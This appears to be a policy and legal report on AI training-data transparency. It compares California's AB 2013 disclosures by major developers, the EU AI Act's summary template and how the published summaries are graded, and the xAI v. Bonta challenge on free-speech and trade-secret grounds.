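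The law requires developers to state the sources of their training data. The most natural reading seems to be that they must name their main datasets and suppliers, though no court has adopted it. The developer of the illustrator's image model would then name LAION-5B, its own crawler and the stock-photo agency. The legislature probably did not intend developers to list every website from which they took a picture, since it replaced a description of each dataset with a high-level summary. But if the developer wrote only "public internet data and licensed images", the words "public internet data" would hardly identify a source and would not identify any owner. The law firm ECJ says that a single collective summary of all the datasets is arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose.

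This would not require a developer to reveal its methods. Hattingh notes that a company can disclose that it filters its data without explaining a new filtering technique. Suppliers' names are more sensitive. xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that rivals would immediately acquire any source they were missing.

The statute also does not define "dataset." A developer could treat everything its crawler collected over five years as one dataset, with one source and one start date, or treat each website as a separate dataset. This choice determines how much the developer has to publish. xAI objected to the missing definition, but the judge observed that xAI used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. That is a fair answer to the claim that nobody knows what a dataset is, but it does not settle where one dataset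 ends and the next begins.

The statute also doesn't define "data point". OpenAI and Meta count tokens, the fragments into which a model breaks text, images or sound, and both report "trillions", which could mean two trillion or 200 trillion. Anthropic reports "billions". Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thinks this is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, and compares it with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. The statute allows developers to give general ranges, but that should not permit a range that excludes the true figure.

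A developer that has crawled the web can say that its datasets include protected data, not just that they "may include" it. The statute requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include "any" such data, so one copyrighted page is enough for a yes. Lawyers at a large developer could defend "may include" on the ground that nobody can check the legal status of billions of web pages, and Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) attributes the general wording partly to this difficulty, but the developer can answer yes without checking them all. The phrase is a little easier to defend for personal information, because a developer that has tried to filter it out may not know whether it succeeded.

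### What the companies posted

The table compares OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* with the statements from Meta and Anthropic. It relies on Goodwin and Johnston for Anthropic's answers, which they quote or describe.

| Company | Sources | Copyrighted material | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public data, data from partners, users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data | Includes data that "may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain | Some data "may include" it, though the company takes steps to reduce the amount |
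| Anthropic | Web pages its crawler collects, data from outside suppliers, labeling services and users, and synthetic data | "May include" material covered by other people's rights | Present "incidentally" in data from the internet |
| Meta | Public and licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, people's interactions with its AI, and synthetic data | Depends on "the nature of the specific data" and on intellectual property law | May include names and other details that people share publicly on its products or give to its AI |

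Meta gives the most information about its sources. An illustrator who posts her drawings publicly on Instagram can learn that Meta uses such posts, which is much more useful to her than the phrase "publicly available data". Meta gives the least information about copyright, because its statement that the answer depends on the data and the law would apply to any dataset.

xAI published what it calls a "limited disclosure" on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued to block the law. Its court filing identifies the disclosure as its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a document that xAI (2025) introduces as a policy on catastrophic and other significant risks, written to comply with SB 53. Members of the public might not think to look there for training data. Popular AI reports that xAI names only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. The company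 told the court that California might well find the disclosure insufficient.

Google's summary uses the same "may include" wording about copyright. AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, lists Stability AI, Midjourney and Character.AI among the other companies that have published summaries.

The companies' answers about dates are no better. OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and writes that it first used its datasets in 2021. That date cannot apply to all its models, because it released GPT-3 in 2020. It presumably applies only to systems that AB 2013 covers. Meta replies that no single date exists because it adds data continuously. Anthropic refers readers to the technical document for each model, but Johnston found no collection period in the one for Claude Opus 4.7. Continuous collection does not prevent a company from giving dates. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for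 Grok 4.5* (2026), written for the European Union, states that the company's crawler collected data from January 2024 to June 2026.

Johnston also compared Anthropic's statement with what others had learned about the company. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world", and it bought printed books, cut them up and scanned them. Its statement omits both the scanned books and the pirated ones that led to its $1.5 billion settlement. Omitting the scanned books is more serious, although Anthropic could argue that it got them from outside suppliers. The omission of the pirated copies is harder to judge, because AB 2013 covers only data used for publicly available systems, and Anthropic kept copies in its library whether or not it trained on them.

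An AI-text detector classified Anthropic's whole statement as machine-written, and the file's title still begins with "[DRAFT]". The statement could still be correct, but both facts add to Johnston's suspicion that nobody at the company investigated its data before answering, which would defeat one of the best reasons for requiring developers to publish. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's statement may be the best among its peers.

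Nearly all of this evidence comes from lawyers and critics who read a few large companies' statements. AB 2013 creates no public register of developers, so it would be hard to calculate what share have complied. Smaller companies that fine-tune models may not know the law applies to them.

### Who can enforce AB 2013?

AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful business practice and so lets prosecutors act on violations of other statutes. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek a court order and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

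The total would depend on how a court counted violations. If each model without a summary were one violation, a developer with 20 such models would owe at most $50,000. If the court counted each Californian subscriber as a violation, a service with a million of them could in theory face $2.5 billion. Courts have wide discretion over the count and the amount, and would be unlikely to impose a penalty close to $2.5 billion for a vague summary.

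Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. No enforcement action is known, and in October 2026 Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* still described enforcement under the Unfair Competition Law as a possibility. California declined to promise not to act against xAI.

xAI's lawsuit may discourage the state from demanding more detail. California has told the appeals court that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepted OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as sufficient, xAI would struggle to show that compliance reveals trade secrets. Challenging those summaries as too vague would help xAI's argument.

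Mondaq's *Countdown to 2026* notes that, according to legislative analysis, private parties can also enforce AB 2013. In principle they can, but the Unfair Competition Law requires them to have lost money or property because of the violation. The illustrator would say that she lost a license fee, and the developer would reply that the copying of her drawing caused that loss, not the missing summary. If she based her Unfair Competition Law claim on the copying instead, federal copyright law would probably preempt it.

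Winning would not help her much either. Private plaintiffs under this law can get a court order and recover money or property the defendant took from them, but not damages. The court might order the developer to post a summary, but it would not have to mention her drawing. A later bill about copyrighted training material, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), would have given her a much stronger claim. As introduced, it let copyright owners sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater.

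A paying customer could have a better case than the illustrator. If a design studio subscribed to an image generator because the developer falsely claimed to use only licensed pictures, the studio could argue that the false claim cost it the subscription fee. The risk of such a lawsuit gives developers a good reason to avoid false statements, but not vague ones.

### Why candor is risky

Developers that name their datasets are easier for rights holders to sue. In February 2023 Meta published a paper listing Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data for its first LLaMA model. Authors sued Meta that July and cited the paper in their complaint. In the paper on its next model, released the same month, Meta described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

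Meta won on the main claim over training in 2025, when a judge found that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. So disclosure did not make Meta liable, but it helped start a lawsuit that lasted years and gave the authors access to internal company documents.

A developer could owe far more in copyright damages than in penalties for failing to disclose its training data. Copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work that its owner registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A developer that named a dataset of 100,000 registered books would risk at least $75 million if a court rejected its fair-use defense. Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 a book, which is more than the maximum penalty for one violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

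This explains why companies avoid naming sources, but not why they say only that their training data "may" include copyrighted work. Confirming it would add almost nothing to a rights holder's case, because people already assume that large models learn from copyrighted work, and such use can be licensed or qualify as fair use.

OpenAI's copyright counsel also told California lawmakers in December 2025 that they should not make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025). A higher penalty under AB 2013 would probably not produce more candid summaries unless the state also specified which sources a developer must name, because a court is unlikely to punish a company for omitting something the law does not clearly require.

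## What does the European Union require, and how informative are the published summaries?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. The form requires more detail than California's AB 2013, including the names of large public datasets and of the websites that supplied the most content. The largest developers published no summaries for months after the duty began. They have since published dozens, but researchers give most of them about a C for transparency and a lower grade for usefulness. Small open projects score much higher, partly because they have less to list.

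### What the AI Act requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Recital 107, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". The summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights under EU law, while taking trade secrets into account.

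These aims conflict. After a consultation that drew more than 430 responses, the European Commission settled on a compromise in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission decided that listing individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires, though the European Parliament has called for itemized lists.

The duty applies to any model on the EU market, wherever its provider is based. It also covers free and open-source models, which the Act exempts from some other duties. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, but need not cover material that a model merely looks up while answering a question.

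A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to name the original model and describe only the data it added. AB 2013 is unclear on this point. The EU rules are stricter than AB 2013 about updates. A provider that keeps training a model on new data must revise the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### The template, field by field

| Part of the template | What the provider must publish | What it need not publish |
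|---|---|---|
| General information | Its name, the model's version and EU release date, types of content, languages, latest collection date, and a size range for each kind of data | Exact sizes, or the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of large datasets, with links, and a description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has licenses from rights holders, and for what kinds of data | Who the rights holders are |
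| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, and a description of the others | Names that are not already public |
| Crawled websites | Its crawlers' names, purposes and behavior, the collection period, the types of site, and the most-scraped domains | Other domains, individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on people's use of its models or other products, and which products | How much it used |
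| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | How much it used |
| Other sources | A description of, for example, scanned books or examples written by paid workers | Individual items |
| Copyright opt-outs | The steps it took to respect them | Which owners opted out |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoided or removed such content | Details of its filters |

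The size ranges reveal little. For text, a provider chooses among only three ranges, with the dividing lines at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Maynard compared 11 models in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, were both in the top range. That range has no upper limit, so it will become less informative as training datasets grow.

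The dataset names are more useful. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the provider used, measured after filtering. Suppose the developer of the illustrator's image model used 500 million images from public datasets, including 300 million from LAION-5B. The threshold would be 15 million images, so the developer would have to name LAION-5B and, if possible, link to it. The illustrator could then search LAION-5B for her fox drawing. She would also learn the crawler's name and could check her visitor records for it.

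A photographer reading a developer's published summary would not learn which stock-photo agency licensed images to the developer. The Commission reasons that rights holders who signed a license already know about it. But an agency can sign on behalf of its photographers, who may not know which developers have their pictures.

The template's section on other sources is useful because it covers material such as the scanned books that Anthropic's California statement omits. The section gives self-digitized material as an example, so a developer that trained an EU model on scanned books would have to describe them.

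The template's section on synthetic data closes a possible loophole. Without it, a developer could train an unreleased model on pirated novels, have it write stories, train a second model on those stories, and report only synthetic data. The section requires developers to provide information about the unreleased model, including a general description of its training data if rights holders need it and the developer knows what the data was.

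Developers give a yes-or-no answer about whether they trained on user data, which is harder to make vague than a description. According to Maynard, OpenAI and Meta said they did, while the developers of SmolLM3 and of Apertus, an open Swiss model, said they did not.

The section on copyright opt-outs reflects a difference between EU and US law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved that right. Website owners often try to reserve it with a robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should avoid. Providers must describe which opt-out methods they honored, but they don't have to show that they honored any particular owner's opt-out.

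### One million websites

A provider that trains on content it crawled from the web must list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms, broadly those with fewer than 250 employees, must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

A large developer that trained its model on pages from one million domains would have to list 10% of them, or 100,000. A small firm has to list 5% of its domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer, so one that used the same million would list 1,000. The 1,000 limit affects only small firms that crawl more than 20,000 domains. A small firm that crawled 10,000 would list 500.

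A national newspaper would probably be among the 100,000 names. The illustrator's website, with a few dozen pages, would almost certainly be among the 900,000 the large developer left out. If she kept her portfolio on a large hosting service instead, the list might include the service, but it would not show whether the crawler had visited her pages, because providers list only main domain names such as "example.com".

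The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped and used content from a domain that isn't on the list. This would give the illustrator a limited form of membership access that covers her website but not her drawing.

It is also unclear how to calculate the top 10%. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, points out that providers could apply the threshold separately to text, images and other kinds of data, or to everything together. If all one million domains supplied text and 400,000 also supplied images, separate lists would contain 100,000 and 40,000 names, with some overlap, while a combined list would contain 100,000.

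The template does not define how to measure the size of a site's content either. A photograph takes up far more storage than a news article, so a ranking by file size would favor photo-sharing sites and could push newspapers off the list. The Commission wants the list to be representative across kinds of data, which should rule out the most lopsided rankings but still leaves providers some choice.

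Groups that wanted more disclosure were unhappy with the compromise. The European Federation of Journalists, which had repeatedly asked for more detail, criticized the final template in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025). Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own template, wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Even so, a list of 100,000 websites would reveal far more than any large developer has published in California.

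### Dates and fines

The duty took effect in stages:

- **August 2, 2025:** providers had to publish a summary for any new model by the time they put it on the EU market.
- **August 2, 2026:** the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty.
- **August 2, 2027:** providers must have published summaries for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

For the older models, providers can leave gaps if they cannot find the information despite their best efforts, or if finding it would be disproportionately hard, but they must state and justify those gaps. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that a provider might present a new release as an update to an old model to use the later deadline. This would be harder with a model trained from scratch than with a minor revision.

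A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

These penalties give providers a much stronger reason to be candid than California's do. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, which could outweigh the fear of copyright claims. But the AI Office would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a vague answer. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* also warns that the summaries themselves may expose providers to legal claims.

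The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a provider used a particular work. As the Law Society notes, rights holders who go to court must still prove that the developer used their content and infringed their rights.

### The first five summaries

In December 2025, four months after the AI Act's duty to publish training-data summaries began, Open Future looked for the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reports finding a single sentence about GPT-5's training data and short paragraphs about the others. All three companies had acknowledged the duty by signing the Act's Code of Practice.

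Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched more widely in January 2026. They found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI that followed the template, but they found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and graded all five.

Their method divides the template into 242 small questions, or metrics. For example, one metric covers the provider's name and another its contact details. An evaluator gives each answer 1 point if it is sufficient, half a point if it is partly sufficient and none if it is missing or unclear, then multiplies the result by a weight for the question's importance. The researchers average the results into two scores:

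- **Transparency** measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct.
- **Usefulness** measures whether readers can find the document, understand it and act on it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
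| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The method depends partly on the researchers' judgment, since they chose the weights and decided what counted as sufficient. One person scored each summary, and another then checked the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but having two people score separately would have better tested whether others would reach the same result. The researchers also treated optional fields as compulsory, so a provider can lose points without breaking any rule. They acknowledge that they did not test the method with rights holders, model providers or regulators.

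The scores also depend on what kind of data a developer used, because the method skips questions that do not apply. Bria AI reports that it trained only on licensed data. The template requires very little information about such data, so Bria AI's high score doesn't mean that readers learn much about its sources. Correctness is part of the transparency score, but the researchers could not compare the documents they graded with the training data.

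Microsoft received its low score for a document it had not labeled as its EU summary. It released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish one. But the document was still poor. In the section on public datasets, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the section on user data.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can complete the template, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing for most of the form, because a company with thousands of employees can name its crawler and the public datasets it downloaded. It is less convincing for the list of websites, because Apertus and SmolLM3 relied on datasets that others had compiled and had no crawled domains of their own to list. Small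 open projects are also less attractive targets for copyright lawsuits.

### Why the largest developers waited

Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not respond. The template had been public for six months by then, and Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was already questioning whether leading companies were complying.

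Open Future offers two other explanations. The companies may have been buying time until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish a full summary first. They may also have been reluctant to show that they all train on much the same material, which is whatever public data they can get. If so, their lists of top websites would be nearly identical and reveal little of commercial value.

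Many summaries appeared around the time enforcement began, which fits the first explanation well. The second is harder to judge without the lists. Fear of lawsuits would explain the same behavior, since a list that reveals nothing to competitors could still give a publisher valuable evidence.

### From 39 summaries to 80

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin runs a public tracker of the summaries. By early August 2026, it had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them, mostly at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It judged that another 20 models should have had a summary.

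By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. The number of summaries had doubled, but the share of listed models with one had fallen from 66% to 63%. Even 63% overstates the industry's compliance, because the 80 include summaries for several old Microsoft models that are not due until 2027.

The count of missing summaries is preliminary and may be too high, because providers can use one summary for several models if its contents would be identical. The lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it acknowledges that OpenAI might not need a separate one if Sol is based on Luna. Providers could remove this doubt by listing every model a summary covers, as the Commission's notice already requires.

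Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, Anthropic for six, and OpenAI and IBM for four each. IBM's four are surprising given its full marks for data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but a company can evidently publish a lot about its data and still omit the summary that EU law requires.

These are some of the grades on the tracker in December:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
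|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
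| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

No graded summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI scores above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. Six summaries from smaller developers score an A or A+ for transparency. The choice of grading weights can't explain a gap this wide, although a different method might well reorder the companies in the middle.

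A developer that releases its model's weights may still publish a poor summary. DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models, gets some of the lowest grades. The best grades go mostly to projects whose purpose includes openness about data. Adobe and NVIDIA are large companies that do somewhat better than the leading AI developers, and both sell mainly to customers who may ask where the data came from.

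The tracker also shows that the law can reach developers outside Europe and the United States. In August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December, it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

### What a vague answer looks like

The AI Accountability Lab found similar problems in many of the August summaries:

- **Websites:** no provider named the specific sites it had crawled. Anthropic's summary did not name any, although Reddit sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments.
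- **Crawlers:** some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. Website owners also need the name to block a crawler.
- **Public datasets:** most providers named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which of its dated releases they had used.
- **Dates:** Anthropic gave a date up to which it had collected "some data", leaving open when it collected the rest.
- **Illegal content:** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.
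- **Models:** Google used one document for whole families of models, even where the models differed significantly.

The missing lists of websites are the most serious of these failures. The template requires these lists, which are the main thing a rights holder could learn in Europe but not in California. The Common Crawl problem would be the easiest to fix. Each release is a snapshot from a particular period, so if a provider named the release it used, a publisher could search it for its own pages. The provider knows which files it downloaded, and naming them would reveal nothing about how it filtered them.

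Some summaries are hard to find, which limits their usefulness even when they are complete. The lab had to do a lot of searching by hand and found some almost by accident. OpenAI, for example, put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its documentation for each model. The Commission requires providers to post summaries visibly on their websites and wherever they distribute the model, but it keeps no central register. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office create one, with an online form. A register would also make it obvious which summaries are missing, something that volunteers and a university lab currently have to work out.

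### The AI Office's first inquiries

The AI Office dealt with providers cooperatively before August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents some of them. Just before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was expected to address priorities such as safety and security first.

The office's first formal requests for information, in late August, covered copyright as well as safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies included developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions. She did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta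 and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one and then a fine for failing to reply. The office can also demand specific changes, such as corrections to the summary, before it considers a fine for breaking the disclosure duty itself. As of early December, no fine over a training-data summary is known.

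The office can easily prove that a summary is missing, but it is harder to prove that one is too vague. The office would have to decide, for instance, whether a sentence about news, blogs and forums counts as a "comprehensive description" of crawled sites. The list of top domains is a much clearer test, because the template requires names and, by the lab's August count, nobody had supplied them.

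People outside the companies can give the office only limited help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a public complaint tool, but the tool covers providers of AI systems that the office supervises, while the duty to publish a summary applies to providers of models. The illustrator could try to use it against a company that provides both. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for reporting the model's provider. Employees can use the whistleblower tool, and Article 87 has protected them since August. They may be the only people who know which websites a missing list should contain.

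## Does compelled disclosure violate free speech or trade-secret rights?

No court has finally decided whether a state can make AI developers describe their training data. The main test is *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, now before the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. xAI claims that California's AB 2013 forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a trial judge refused to suspend the law but thought the free-speech claim might succeed. The judge found the trade-secret claim weaker because xAI had not specifically identified its secrets.

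### From the complaint to the appeal

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the lawsuit continued.

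To get the order, xAI had to show that it would probably win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favored xAI. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that xAI had not shown it would probably win any of its claims. But he rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue. According to PPC Land, xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement because it plainly did not want to disclose more and the state would not rule out acting against it.

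Refusing an injunction does not settle whether a law is valid, as Mondaq notes. Bernal was predicting the result from limited evidence. xAI could lose its appeal and still win at trial with more evidence, or win the appeal and lose later. But the appeals court's reasoning would guide the trial court, especially on which free-speech test applies.

xAI appealed on March 17. It called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief, as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The Ninth Circuit heard the argument on November 18, and no decision is known as of early December.

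### Which free-speech test applies?

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as to speak. Companies have this right too, and it covers statements of plain fact, so California has to justify even a duty to publish the size of a dataset. How strong the justification must be depends on which of three tests the court uses. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the tests, and the last column shows how they apply to AB 2013.

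| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Likely result for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Required disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information in commerce | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Survives |
| *Central Hudson* | Other regulation of commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
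| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Fails |

In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that fact. Most of AB 2013's twelve items fit this test well. The date when a developer began collecting data, for example, is factual and hardly controversial. Copyright is more contentious, but a developer can disclose that its data includes copyrighted works without admitting that it used them illegally.

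Courts have interpreted "uncontroversial" more strictly since 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled against a California law on disclosures by crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have since blocked cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risks. AB 2013 is easier to defend because it requires developers to disclose what data they used, but not to say whether it was harmful.

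*Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest, but struck down the ban because it went further than necessary. Under this test, California would have to show that people can use the summaries and that a less demanding requirement could not achieve much the same result.

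xAI argued for strict scrutiny. It cited a 1988 Supreme Court decision against a state that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity. This helps xAI, because a percentage is as factual as anything in AB 2013. But the fundraisers had to state it while appealing for a cause, which the Court treated as fully protected speech. A page about datasets on a company's website does not interfere with a message in the same way.

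If strict scrutiny applied, California would probably lose. It would have to explain, for instance, why the public has a compelling need to know when a developer first used a dataset for a 2022 model that few people still use.

xAI also argued that the law favors some viewpoints, because it exempts systems for security, aircraft and national defense, and because its supporters wanted to expose bias in training data. Sokhansanj considers the argument about exemptions weak, since a model's purpose is not an opinion. Bernal rejected the argument about bias because the passage xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, and nothing in the statute regulates what models produce.

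The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained its model on certain medical data. That finding ruled out strict scrutiny for the time being.

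Bernal was inclined to think the disclosures also met *Zauderer*'s conditions, but he used *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left open whether they would be useful enough, and whether California was asking for too much. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

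### The trouble with arguing that a summary can be vague

California's position that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions helps the state on trade secrets but makes the law harder to defend under *Central Hudson*. If OpenAI's statement of fewer than 300 words is sufficient, xAI can argue that the phrase "publicly available data" doesn't help anyone choose a chatbot. If the state requires developers to name their data suppliers, the summaries will be more useful but also more likely to reveal valuable information.

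California's best defense may be to justify each required disclosure separately. A hospital could care whether a developer licensed its data or trained on personal information, and a yes or no would tell a rival very little. It is harder to see what the hospital would do with the date the developer first used a dataset.

xAI has a similar problem. It says the information would be useless to consumers but extremely valuable to competitors. Both could be true of a technical detail, since an engineer may recognize the value of a source that means nothing to most customers. But some customers employ engineers too. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points to financial advisers who need to understand their analytical tools, and to buyers in regulated industries who worry about legal liability.

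xAI replies that customers learn more from performance tests, which it already publishes, but those tests cannot show whether a developer had permission to use its data.

### When does disclosure take property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The leading case on how this applies to trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency research data to sell its pesticides. The agency could use the data when it considered competitors' products, and could publish some of it.

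The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that disclosing them can be a taking. The result depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

- **Before October 1972,** the law made no promise of confidentiality, so there was no taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978,** the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect it, so using or publishing it could be a taking.
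- **From October 1978,** the law told companies how the agency could use and disclose their data. Monsanto submitted data anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products, so there was no taking.

If the same approach applies to AB 2013, xAI's claim is weaker for newer models. The release dates for the first four models come from xAI's injunction motion.

| Model | Release | Status of AB 2013 | Could xAI have expected secrecy? |
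|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced | Possibly |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Before the legislature | Possibly, but it had some warning |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed, not yet in force | Hard to argue |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed, not yet in force | Hard to argue |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | In force | Very hard to argue |

Sokhansanj writes that the relevant law is the one in force when the company developed the information, so a model's release date may not be decisive. xAI began developing models in early 2023 and could have trained Grok-4 partly on data it obtained that year. Sokhansanj also writes that applying AB 2013 to older models could strengthen xAI's claim.

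Even for Grok-1, xAI relies on general trade-secret statutes, which let companies sue people who steal or misuse their secrets but do not promise that a state will never require disclosure. Monsanto was in a similar position before 1972, when it had no promise to rely on. However, Monsanto worked in a heavily regulated industry and gave its data to the government in return for a license. xAI needed no license from California to offer a chatbot in 2023, so it had less reason to expect a disclosure duty.

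xAI would prefer a rule under which its expectations don't matter. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farm owners' property by giving union organizers a right to enter it, because the state had removed the owners' right to keep people out. xAI argues that publication removes the same right from the owner of a secret. The difficulty is that the Court in *Monsanto* also called the right to exclude others central to a trade secret, and still asked what the company had expected.

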